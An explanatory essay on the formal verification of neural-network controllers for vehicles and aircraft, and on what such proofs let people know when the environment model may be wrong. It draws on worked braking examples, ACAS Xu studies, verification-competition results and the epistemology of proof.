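# What formal verification of a neural controller lets us know when its environment model is uncertain

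## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A neural controller is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings, or estimates of a vehicle's state, into commands such as steering or braking. Its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Training adjusts the network's many numerical parameters until it does well on examples, but engineers cannot tell from those parameters what it will do in a situation that no test covered. One way to address this is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as required in every case that a mathematical description allows, whereas testing shows this only for the cases tried. A computer program called a verifier usually constructs the proof.

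The proof, however, is about the description rather than the actual road, and whoever wrote the description may have been wrong to believe that it fitted the road closely enough. So what does someone with such a proof know? They may know that the car is safe, or only that it would be safe if the description were right. Or they may know neither, and have only a well-founded belief of some strength.

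### What a verifier proves

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure. A verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property that the system should have. It outputs "yes" or "no", and typically supplements a "no" with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails.

For a neural controller, the system is the network. The property is the specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. For a car, it might be that the car never touches an obstacle. The environment model is all of the proof's assumptions about the world outside the network: the states the vehicle may start in, the physics of its motion, and how its sensors and other road users behave.

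A "yes" is therefore a conditional guarantee. If the environment is as modelled, the system is safe, meaning that it meets the specification. Each condition in the "if" part is a verification assumption. If E is the set of all behaviours that the environment model allows, and Φ is the specification, then the theorem is that for every behaviour in E, the network acting in that environment satisfies Φ, and it does not cover behaviours outside E.

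Seshia and colleagues point out that verifiers of device drivers and similar components could often make E so broad that the real world would hardly fall outside it, because such a component meets its environment at a well-defined interface. For rush-hour traffic, they argue, it may be impossible even to list all the variables a model should contain, and a model that permits nearly anything will produce too many spurious counterexamples to be useful. Their argument is general and not based on measurements, but it is persuasive. If the pedestrian in the model may appear anywhere at any moment, no moving car is safe, so the engineers have to assume something substantial about the world.

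### A car that brakes

In a simple example, a car travels at no more than 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that is at first more than 30 m away. A verifier has proved, by bounding the network's output over whole ranges of input at once, that the network commands full braking at every distance of 30 m or less. Whether the car stops in time now depends on its deceleration, b, which is set by its brakes, its tyres and the road surface.

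Ignoring any delay between the command and the braking, a car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops. In the worst case, the car is moving at the full 20 m/s and does not begin to brake until it is 30 m away. It then needs 400/2b metres to stop, so it stops in time exactly when b is at least 400/60, or about 6.67 m/s². A slower car needs less room, so the same threshold covers every permitted speed.

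On a dry road with b = 8 m/s², the car stops in 25 m, 5 m before the obstacle. On a wet road with b = 5 m/s², it would need 40 m to stop. The square of its speed at the obstacle is 400 − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100, so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

The proof is the same in both cases. The network issues the same command at the same distance, and a verifier run again on the wet morning would return the same "yes".

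### Three things one might claim to know

Someone who holds the proof might claim to know any of the following.

- **The conditional:** if the car can decelerate at 6.67 m/s² or more, and the rest of the environment is as modelled, then the car stops before the obstacle.
- **The antecedent:** this car, on this road, can decelerate at 6.67 m/s² or more, and the rest of the environment is as modelled.
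- **The unconditional claim:** this car stops before this obstacle.

The conditional is true on both roads. Rain does not refute it, because learning that A is false does not show that "if A, then B" is false. The conditional is supported by the mathematics and by whatever reasons there are to trust the software that carried it out. The antecedent needs a different kind of support, such as brake tests, tyre inspections and weather reports, and no theorem about the network supports it. The unconditional claim follows from the conditional and the antecedent together. Test drives could support that claim directly, but the proof supports it only in combination with the antecedent, and philosophers disagree about whether people can come to know something by deducing it from premises they do not know.

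The distinction matters because a certifier who approves a vehicle, or an operator who sends it out, acts on the unconditional claim. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's widely quoted definition, a safety case, the structured argument that a developer submits for approval, must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this definition as its starting point. The operating environment here is the real one. A developer may narrow it, for instance by restricting the car to dry roads, but someone must then find out whether the road is dry.

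John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, had already distinguished the two tasks in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013). Formal verification, he writes, generally takes its premises as given and shows that the conclusion follows from them. A safety case must also justify the claim that the premises are true of the system concerned. He illustrates the difference with a version of the ontological argument for the existence of God, which he had put through a verification system. The proof is formally correct, but it will persuade few readers, and most will re-examine its premises. Rushby calls doubt about whether a conclusion follows "logic doubt", and doubt about whether our knowledge of the system and its surroundings is accurate and complete "epistemic doubt". In his view, automated proof can largely remove logic doubt, which leaves epistemic doubt as the main challenge.

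He also wrote that every software-related incident in commercial aircraft had come from faulty requirements for the whole system, or from a mismatch between those requirements and the ones given to the software engineers. He cites his own earlier paper for this, and it concerned conventional software without neural networks. Requirements also differ from environment models. Still, a proof that the code meets its requirements would have caught none of these faults, because it does not check whether the requirements are right. It would also miss a mistaken environment model, because it does not check whether the model is right either.

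A user may also fail to notice that the guarantee is conditional. Regehr, a computer scientist who tests compilers, recalls a talk in which a well-known verification researcher claimed to have a sound argument that a piece of C code had certain properties. Regehr objected that the analysis did not rule out attacks that corrupt the program's memory. The researcher replied that his result was sound with respect to a model of the C language in which memory errors do not occur. This was correct but of little use to anyone whose program might contain memory errors, which are common in C.

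### Valid arguments and sound ones

The certifier needs to argue that the car stops if its environment is as modelled, that its environment is as modelled, and that the car therefore stops. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The certifier's argument is valid on every road, since validity depends only on form. It is sound on the dry road but not on the wet road, where its conclusion is false.

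An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. Suppose the engineers had assumed more than they needed to in the environment model, namely that the car decelerates at exactly 8 m/s², and that on a certain day the road allows only 7 m/s². Their premise is false, but the car still stops, in about 28.6 m. Because the car can stop safely even when the environment model is wrong, a record of safe stops does not by itself show that the model is right.

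The example also shows why a model's level of detail matters. Rushby observes that a detailed simulation of a braking system gives the exact deceleration in given circumstances, which is more than a safety argument needs, but gives only indirect access to the maximum stopping distance, which the argument may well need. Doubts about a simple bound should be easier to settle than doubts about the full equations behind it. "At least 6.67" is safer to assume than "exactly 8" because it is true on more roads and supports the same conclusion.

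The word "sound" has other uses in this field. A sound verifier never answers "safe" for a model that is unsafe, but its answer can still be a premise in an unsound argument, as it is in the wet-road example. Rushby (2020) calls the argument of an assurance case sound when its reasoning is valid and its evidence passes some threshold of credibility. (An assurance case is a safety case generalised to cover other properties, such as security.) This is deliberately weaker than the logician's requirement, because people can judge whether evidence is credible but have no separate way to check whether a premise is true. Soundness in the strict sense requires true premises, because a road can be wet even when the evidence that it is dry is credible.

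### Knowledge and luck

A sound argument is not yet knowledge, because a person may have one without any good reason to accept its premises. The traditional analysis of knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* presents it, has three conditions. A person knows a proposition if and only if

1. the proposition is true,
2. the person believes it, and
3. the person is justified in believing it.

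An operator on the wet road may have read the proof, tested the brakes in sunshine the week before, and come to believe, confidently and reasonably, that the car will stop. He does not know this, because the belief is false and so fails the truth condition, though he may still know the conditional. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. On the dry road, someone who has never heard of the proof and simply trusts new cars may correctly believe that this one will stop, but we would not call that knowledge.

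Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that the three conditions together are not enough for knowledge. He noted that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who is justified in believing one proposition and deduces another from it is justified in believing the second too. So a person can deduce a justified belief from a false one, and the deduced belief can turn out to be true for reasons unrelated to the deduction. Gettier described two such situations, and philosophers now call a belief that is justified and true, but true by luck, a Gettier case.

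A handy example, older than Gettier's paper, comes from Bertrand Russell's book *Human Knowledge*. A man looks at a stopped clock, not realising that it has stopped, at a moment when it happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, but he does not know the time. As Griffin (2015) explains in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, Russell used the case only to show that true belief is not knowledge. He did not try to show that the belief was justified. Justification is easy to add, as the philosopher Israel Scheffler argued. Suppose the man has just collected the clock from a repairer, who assured him that it was in perfect working order. He now has a justified true belief about the time, but still does not know it.

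The certifier relies on the environment model roughly as this man relies on the clock. He reasons correctly from what the clock shows, assuming it is running, and the certifier reasons correctly from the theorem, assuming the world is as modelled. Either assumption may be reasonable but false, and the conclusion may still be true. Rushby, who discusses the clock example, expects people who work in assurance to blame the justification, because an assurance case of this quality would be criticised for not considering whether the clock might be faulty. That criticism is fair to a man who merely glances at a clock, but less obviously fair to one who has just paid the repairer. A developer who has tested the brakes is more like the second man.

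Few philosophers now think that justified true belief is sufficient for knowledge, although most accept that each of the three conditions is necessary. One natural repair is to require that the belief not rest on any false presupposition. But according to introductory notes from the University of Edinburgh (2024), many beliefs that we take to be knowledge have some false presupposition in the background, and it is difficult to define "presupposition" so that the requirement rules out the stopped-clock case without also ruling out those beliefs.

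This problem arises immediately in verification, because every environment model contains statements that are strictly false. The braking calculation above assumes no delay between command and braking, but every real car has some delay. At b = 8, the car would stop 5 m short of the obstacle with no delay. It covers 20 m in a second, so it still stops in time if the delay is under a quarter of a second. At b = 6.67 there is no margin, so any delay makes the car hit the obstacle.

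## What a verified neural controller has been proved to do

One formula was enough for the braking example because the network issued a single command that did not change. Most neural controllers compute a new command many times a second, and each command affects the network's next input. A slight steering error may be harmless at first but put the car in a position where the network steers worse. For this reason, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) warn in *Case Study* that a safe network does not immediately imply a safe vehicle. Closed-loop verification analyses the network and the modelled vehicle together, as they affect each other over time.

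### Following every run at once

A simulation follows one run from one starting state. Closed-loop verification follows all the runs together by computing with sets of states. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, write the system as

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(o(x_t))),

where x_t is the state at step t, o turns the state into a sensor reading, π is the network, and f is the dynamics, which give the next state. The usual method, reachability analysis, goes as follows.

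1. The engineers choose a set of starting states, such as all speeds between 30 and 30.2 m/s.
2. The verifier works out what the sensors could report in those states, and from this a range that contains every command the network could issue.
3. It puts the states and the commands through the dynamics, which gives a set containing every state the system could be in at the next step.
4. It checks that this set contains no unsafe state, takes it as the new starting set, and repeats the process up to a time limit.

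Computing the exact reachable set is usually intractable, so at each step the verifier encloses it in a larger set with a simple shape, such as a box. This over-approximation may contain states the system can never reach. If it contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results on neural controllers from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. In one example, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of a car that follows another. The gap starts at between 79 and 100 m, with the car in front travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the car behind at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The car in front then slows down at a fixed setting. The specification requires that for five seconds the gap never falls below 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4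 seconds. All four tools in the 2026 competition verified this, the slowest in just over three seconds.

The result covers every combination of starting values in those ranges, but not a front car that brakes harder, or the sixth second.

### Two ways to bound a network

Neural networks make the second step difficult. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a very small network as an illustration. It has one input, x, and two hidden neurons, and its output, u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), always equals x.

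One approach rewrites the network exactly as a problem that an existing kind of solver can handle. For a ReLU network, this can be a set of constraints, with an equation for each weighted sum and a condition that each neuron is either active or at zero. The verifier adds the constraints that the input lies in the chosen range and the output breaks the required property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the problem is NP-complete, so large networks are intractable in the worst case. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, postpones splitting the problem into a neuron's active and inactive cases. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, it often didn't need to split on the rest.

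Ivanov and colleagues used a tool called Verisig, which rewrites a network with smooth neurons as a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous change with discrete jumps. The vehicle is already modelled as a hybrid system, so an existing program can analyse the network and the vehicle together.

The other approach, bound propagation, pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. It is faster but loses information. Suppose the small network above controls a system whose next state is x − u. Since u = x, the next state is always 0. If x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 1. A verifier that keeps only these ranges doesn't use the fact that u equals x, so it computes a range of −2 to 2 for x − u. This range doubles with each step, reaching −32 to 32 after five, even though the true state is 0 from the first step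 onward.

Better methods track how the output depends on the input. Estornell and colleagues use a family of methods that bound every operation between two linear functions of the input. CROWN is the best known of these. For the small network this gives x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ x + 0.5, so the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the range halves at each step instead of doubling. Splitting the starting set into positive and negative x tightens the bounds further. Each neuron is then in a known case, so the linear bounds are exact and the verifier finds that the next state is 0.

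Splitting adds computation because the verifier must analyse every piece. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tool CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to verify a controller for a four-rotor drone. Analysing the rest of the system can take longer than analysing the network. In a study of a small racing car with a laser scanner, Ivanov and colleagues found that the network accounted for only about a tenth of the verification time. Most of the time went to the models of the car and, above all, of what the scanner would measure.

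### Certificate functions

A reachability proof stops at its time limit. An alternative that avoids this is to find a function of the state whose properties guarantee the specification. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls such a function a certificate, and the requirements on it a proof rule. The usual certificate for safety is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state. If x′ is the state that follows x when the network is in control, B must meet three conditions:

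1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(x′) ≤ 0 as well.

The system starts where the barrier function B is at most zero, it can never leave that region, and the region contains no unsafe state. This proves that the system is safe for all time without computing its trajectories. In continuous time, the condition for staying in the region is that B never rises above zero along any trajectory that starts with B at or below zero.

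The braking car has a simple barrier function that meets all three conditions. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, which is at most 20 m/s, and b the deceleration under full braking, fixed at 6.67 m/s². The function B = v²/(2b) − d is the car's stopping distance minus its distance to the obstacle. At the start, B is negative because d is more than 30 m and the car needs at most 30 m to stop. If the car reaches the obstacle while still moving, d is 0 and B is positive. Beyond 30 m, B cannot exceed zero at any permitted speed. Within 30 m, the car brakes fully, so its stopping distance and d shrink at the same rate and B stays constant.

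On the wet road, the car decelerates at only 5 m/s², so the needed distance in this formula shrinks only three quarters as fast as the remaining distance. B therefore rises as the car brakes, and the third condition fails. A certificate depends on the assumed dynamics as much as a reachable set does.

For complicated systems, it is hard to find any B. Abate describes training a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Training uses sample runs of the model, and a solver then uses the full model to check that the rule holds at every state, not only the sampled ones. A certificate is sufficient for safety, but the system may still be safe if the search finds none.

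### The theorem

Both methods prove theorems of the same form. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) states this form precisely. It defines a system as s = (X, X₀, Y, U, h, F_d, F_m), where X is the set of all states, X₀ the set of starting states, Y the set of possible observations, and U the set of commands. The network h turns an observation into a command. F_d is a set of dynamics functions, each of which gives the next state from the present state and command. F_m is a set of measurement functions, each of which gives the observation that the sensors produce in a state.

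Choosing one starting state, one dynamics function and one measurement function, and letting the system run, produces a trace, which is a sequence of states. The system satisfies the specification φ, written s ⊨ φ, if φ is true of every trace. An assumption A restricts the starting states, the dynamics functions and the measurement functions, and s_A is the system under that restriction. V(A) is the outcome of trying to verify φ under A. It is T (true) if the verifier has guaranteed φ, and F (false) in all other cases. The conditional guarantee is then

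V(A) = T ⟹ s_A ⊨ φ.

A sound verifier returns "true" under A only if every trace of the modelled system, restricted to A, satisfies φ. Whether a given program is a sound verifier is a separate question.

The definition of A shows that verification assumptions are of three kinds:

- **Starting states.** In the car-following example these are the ranges for the gap and the two speeds.
- **Dynamics.** These cover how the vehicle responds to commands and also how other agents behave, such as how hard the car in front brakes.
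- **Observation.** These cover what the sensors report in each state. In the car-following example the network receives the exact gap and the exact speeds.

Verification requires no assumptions about how the network h behaves, because the verifier has the network itself, as a list of numbers.

A also depends partly on how the verification is done. Ruchkin and colleagues divide the space of starting states and model parameters into small cells, try to verify each cell separately, and take A to be the union of the cells where this succeeds. The edge of A may therefore mark where the vehicle becomes unsafe in the model, or only where the tool lacked the precision or time to complete the proof. Engineers can also make verification easier by choosing a narrower A, but the theorem then applies less often.

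### When verification fails

Ruchkin and colleagues assign V(A) = F when there is a counterexample, when the computed sets grew too large to be conclusive, or when the program ran out of time, so F does not mean that the system is unsafe. In the small example above, suppose the specification is that the state stays between −3 and 3. The system meets it easily, but the crude method fails to verify it because the range it computes reaches −4 to 4 at the second step.

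In the competition results, Sasaki and colleagues record each attempt as verified, falsified or unknown. On one of two controllers for a double pendulum, the tool CORA returned "unknown". CROWN-Reach verified the same controller in 67 seconds after splitting the starting set into 225 pieces, and a third tool, JuliaReach, verified it in about 14 minutes. The pendulum did satisfy its specification in the model, but CORA's bounds were too loose to prove it.

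"Falsified" is a stronger result because it means that the tool found a run of the model that breaks the specification, but it also depends on the assumptions. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command between readings. Three tools verified the network under that assumption. The fourth, immrax, can only represent a network that updates continuously. Under that assumption, the same network breaks the specification, and a simulation from a corner of the starting set confirms this.

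In a second benchmark, VerticalCAS, the result can depend on how the pilot is assumed to respond. Its networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For most advisories, the pilot may choose among several accelerations. In one case, the other aircraft is about 130 feet below and the pilot's own aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second. If the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, three tools verify that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically over the ten steps that the specification covers. If the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together, two of those tools find a violation. The specification requires safety under every choice the pilot might make, but the organisers let tools that could not handle all the choices fix one rule in advance. A "verified" result under the middle rule is correct, but it covers only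 a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration.

### ACAS Xu: two specifications for the same networks

The theorem is also only as useful as the specification φ. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that making a system behave "as desired" is a highly ambiguous goal, and that a formal specification has to remove the ambiguity. It does so by picking one meaning, which may be the wrong one.

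ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up the right manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers compressed an early version of the table into 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 MB, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The chosen network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

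Katz and colleagues verified the networks alone. Each of their specifications concerns a single decision and states that the output has a given property for every input in a given range. For instance, they proved for 42 networks that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder directly ahead. They also proved for 41 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Four attempts to prove this second property ran out of time.

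Two of the properties were false. One said that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow, but Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The specification was wrong, so they left the networks unchanged. The other false property concerned one network's advice when the aircraft are far apart vertically. The counterexample showed that the network differed from the original table, and the developers planned to fix this by retraining. A counterexample shows that a network does not meet its specification, and people then have to decide which of the two to change.

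None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work, and Bak and Tran (2022) took it up in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They modelled the whole encounter under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. The two aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. An encounter is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

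Bak and Tran made the analysis feasible by changing the system slightly, so that it rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so the verifier can run it on each one instead of bounding its outputs. Bak and Tran also worked backwards from the unsafe states, which they divided into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, they computed, second by second, which earlier states could have led to it. If this chain reaches a permitted starting state, the modified system has an unsafe encounter, and replaying that encounter with the original networks shows whether it also occurs with them.

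They usually found one within a minute. In one encounter, the intruder comes into range, the network immediately advises a turn, and the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back into that path.

These findings are compatible with the earlier proofs. Katz and colleagues' specifications constrain the network's output for every input in a region, whereas Bak and Tran's requires that the aircraft never come too close at any step of any trace. A network can give permitted advice at each step and still cause a collision, because the sequence of advice is unsafe or the right advice comes too late. In the first of the two encounters, the network does advise a turn when the intruder appears, which is the kind of behaviour the single-decision properties require.

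Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for Bak and Tran's method. They simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft began at different altitudes, and only about seven were unsafe. The aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those, whereas their method found an unsafe encounter at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran did prove the system safe in a restricted case, in which the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It holds for the system with rounding, and they say it does not carry over to the original networks. The speeds are around the speed of sound, which few unmanned aircraft reach. The model also checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined speed above 1,000 feet per second can cross the whole danger zone, which is 1,000 feet wide, between checks. The theorem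 therefore shows only that the aircraft are never too close at the moments of checking, though Bak and Tran note that known techniques would extend the analysis to continuous time. This limitation does not affect the unsafe encounters, because aircraft that are too close at a check are too close in the model.

Even "never too close" may not be the right specification. No system can protect a slow aircraft from a fast intruder that is determined to hit it, so developers have usually judged collision avoidance by how much it reduces the number of near collisions across many simulated encounters. A system can do well by that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the second encounter. A third φ, that the system never makes a safe encounter unsafe, might be closer to what people want, but neither proof shows whether the system satisfies it.

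### What the tools can handle

The ACAS Xu networks are small by present standards, and closed-loop verification still works only at about that scale. Sasaki and colleagues report that no network in the 2026 competition had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the most inputs any network had was 12. They add that tools can analyse some larger networks in isolation. In a closed loop, approximation errors build up each time the network and the vehicle interact, so a controller that updates frequently is harder to verify than its size suggests.

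The verified runs are also short. No tool verified a benchmark over its full set of starting states for longer than 20 seconds. A spacecraft-docking problem with a 40-second limit remains unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear specification. Only CORA reported verifying a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and only after shrinking the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. The organisers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, and the returning tools' verdicts hardly changed. The main progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

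Controllers that work from camera images are even harder to verify. A slight change in the camera's angle can alter every pixel, so a bound that lets each pixel vary separately would be too loose to prove anything. Estornell and colleagues divide the scene into objects and work out how each one moves in the image as the state changes. This gives true over-approximations for simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole. Other researchers use a second neural network to generate the images that the camera might capture, but the computed set may miss some images that could occur, so the result is no longer a proof about the camera.

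Meanwhile, robotics is moving towards much larger networks. Manganaris and colleagues observe that growing complexity has made learned controllers useful but also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its training as well as its size. The 2026 competition included two controllers for the same navigation task, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers had trained one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states at a time, to make it more robust. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

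## From the proof to the program that runs

A conditional guarantee depends on both the computer that runs the verifier and the one in the car or aircraft that runs the network. Either can undermine the guarantee even if the environment model is right. A faulty verifier may print "verified" when no proof exists. If the vehicle's computer calculates differently from the network in the theorem, the theorem may be true but not apply to the vehicle.

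### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes how mathematicians usually gain confidence in a theorem through a social process, in which the written proof is only one step. The author explains the proof to colleagues and, if they find it believable, writes it up for a journal, whose referees read it. Readers who accept it restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture, published in 1879, was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw.

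De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that program verification was bound to fail, because nobody does any of this with the proofs it produces. Those proofs are long, tedious and specific to one program. In the earlier conference version of their paper, a programmer submits 300 lines of code to an imaginary verifier and returns hours later to find the message "VERIFIED", followed by a 20,000-line proof. In their view, he can only believe it blindly or not at all.

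Neural controllers fit this description even better than the programs of the 1970s did. CROWN-Reach's result for the drone controller depends on 1,024 separate computations. Nobody will read them, and anyone who did would learn little about why the drone is safe.

One of their examples counts against their argument, however. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same mathematical object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced another proof, which agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group withdrew to think again. The agreement of independent calculations changed people's minds after reading the proofs had failed to. A user of verifiers can get a similar check by running a second tool.

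One objection to trusting the social process, discussed in the introduction to a reprint of De Millo and colleagues' paper, is that almost anything, including propaganda, might convince people in the right circumstances. The reply given there is that the processes of mathematics are highly evolved, contain little that is arbitrary, and winnow out bad proofs. But if winnowing is the reason to trust them, a mechanical process that removes bad proofs at least as well should deserve as much trust.

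The philosopher James Fetzer, who later attacked verification on other grounds, also thought that De Millo and colleagues had misunderstood proof. According to Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer regarded most published proofs as sketches, which mathematicians discuss to find out whether a complete formal proof lies behind them. A complete formal proof needs no such discussion, because each step either follows a stated rule or does not.

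### Taking a computer's word for it

The four-colour theorem raised the same worry within mathematics. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer, which checked far more cases than a person could. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was not a traditional proof, because nobody could read it through and check it. He described it as a traditional proof with a gap filled by the results of a well-designed experiment. On this view, people may know the theorem, but partly in the way they know an experimental result. Some years later Ulrich Schmidt found an error in Appel and Haken's procedure, and they published a correction in 1989.

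Tyler Burge, another philosopher, compared relying on a computer with relying on what another person tells us. He distinguishes two ways a belief can be warranted. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains, a person with a justification can cite reasons for the belief, whereas a person with an entitlement need not be able to. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), Burge holds that a hearer has a default entitlement to rely on the rationality of a source. This entitlement is a priori, meaning that its force does not come from observation, though observation can still defeat it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes that he later extended this work to computer-aided reasoning, the subject of a paper he published in 1998.

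If Burge is right, someone who reads "verified" and has no reason for doubt can know the conditional much as they would know a theorem a mathematician told them. Tymoczko would say this knowledge is partly empirical, and Burge would say it need not be. The disagreement matters little to a certifier, who needs empirical knowledge of the brakes and the road anyway. It matters more that, on both views, evidence of faults in the software would, if believed, remove the justification for believing the conditional. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater.

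Some verifiers have faults of this kind. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested past versions of ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, on neural-network programs whose correct verdicts they already knew. The versions from around 2022 and 2023 returned many wrong "safe" verdicts because one of the tool's proof methods was implemented incorrectly. Nobody had noticed the fault until an earlier version of this test set came out. After the developers turned to the problem, wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero. A year later the tool solved 231 problems instead of 162, but it also returned ten wrong verdicts.

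Someone who trusted the faulty version about a program that happened to be safe believed correctly that it was safe, but only by luck, so they did not know it.

### Proof certificates

One way to depend less on the verifier is to separate finding a proof from checking it. The verifier writes out a proof certificate, a record so detailed that a much simpler program, the checker, can confirm every step. The verifier can then be as complicated as its developers like. If a fault leads it to a false conclusion, a correct checker will reject the certificate, because no correct proof of that conclusion exists.

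The small network from the previous section shows how this can work. Its hidden neurons output p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), and the network outputs u = p − q. Suppose a verifier reports that x − u is always below 0.1. The certificate starts from the opposite assumption, x − u ≥ 0.1, and derives a contradiction in each of two cases.

- **If x ≥ 0**, then p = x and q = 0. So u = x, and the assumption becomes 0 ≥ 0.1.
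- **If x ≤ 0**, then p = 0 and q = −x. So u = x again, and the assumption again becomes 0 ≥ 0.1.

In each case the checker only has to combine a few linear equations and inequalities. If no values satisfy a set of linear constraints, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some combination of those constraints gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 0.1. Finding the right combination may take a long search, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possible input.

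In 2022 Omri Isac and others added certificates of this kind to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, and tried them on the ACAS Xu networks. The certificates are still long because a hard problem may need a great many cases. A checker catches mistakes in the steps, although De Millo and colleagues had dismissed machine checking in advance, arguing that human provers would still make mistakes that no social process would ever catch. The checker is also a short program that many people can read and every user of the tool relies on, so it can go through much the same social process as an important theorem.

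The user still has to trust the checker and the computer that runs it, either of which may have a fault. The user also has to trust that the constraints represent the intended network and specification correctly. If they don't, the certificate proves a different statement. A certificate about the network alone does not cover the calculations that a closed-loop verifier does with the vehicle's dynamics, so the user has to trust those too.

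The checker also has to be simple. SV-COMP, a yearly competition for software verifiers, penalises verdicts without a valid proof. But Manino and colleagues point out that it validates the proofs by running other specialised verifiers, which may also be wrong, so they compared verdicts only with correct answers they had established independently.

### Can a theorem be about a machine?

Even a correct proof is a piece of mathematics, while the computer in the car is a physical object. In the 1960s the computer scientist Tony Hoare called programming an exact science, in which deductive reasoning from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that this confuses algorithms with programs. An algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove theorems about. A program, in Fetzer's sense, is a causal model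 of an algorithm, held in a machine's memory, that makes the machine behave in a certain way. As Barwise quotes him, computers are complex causal systems, and people can know how they behave only with the uncertainty of all empirical knowledge. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, guarantee how a program will perform.

The article drew angry letters. *Editorial Process Verification*, one of those the journal printed, objected that Fetzer had misrepresented the field's purpose as an absolute guarantee. Bevier and two colleagues replied more constructively. They treated verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions, and argued that the difference between a physical logic gate and the corresponding mathematical function is too small to matter.

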